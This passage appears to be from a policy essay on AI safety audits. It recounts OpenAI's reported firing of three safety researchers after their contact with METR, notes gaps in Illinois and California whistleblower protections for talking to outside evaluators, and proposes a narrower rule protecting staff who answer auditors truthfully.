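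On October 9, 2026, ten days after signing the accord, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out.

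The three researchers dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee might have the job of talking to an evaluator and still break a rule about what to share. Either way, the dispute matters for audits because other employees have to guess what they are allowed to say. An engineer who knows that Model X's 300 attacks were really 30 may decide it is safer to answer only the exact question the auditor asks.

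Whistleblower laws don't clearly protect that engineer. Illinois protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the state agency, the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain managers and colleagues inside the company. The list doesn't include outside auditors or evaluators. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger, or that the company has violated the act. A remark about repeated prompts might not meet that standard. California's SB 53, which was in force when OpenAI dismissed the researchers, names a similar set of recipients.

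Protecting everything an employee tells an evaluator would go too far. An evaluator may work with several competitors, and a developer has good reason to keep its training methods and model weights secret. A narrower rule could read:

The developer must give its staff and its outside auditor a written list of information that staff may not share. The list may not include test results, test methods or safety incidents. The auditor may interview anyone who ran or reviewed a test, without a manager present. The developer may not punish an employee for truthfully answering the auditor's questions about anything not on the list. A developer that dismisses an employee over contact with the auditor must send its reasons to the supervising agency within five days.

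The rule would still let a company fire someone who leaked model weights. The agency could not veto dismissals, but it would have the list and the company's reasons, and could ask the auditor what the employee had disclosed. The rule should also cover evaluators who work without a formal audit contract, as METR often does, because the most useful warning may come before anyone commissions an audit.
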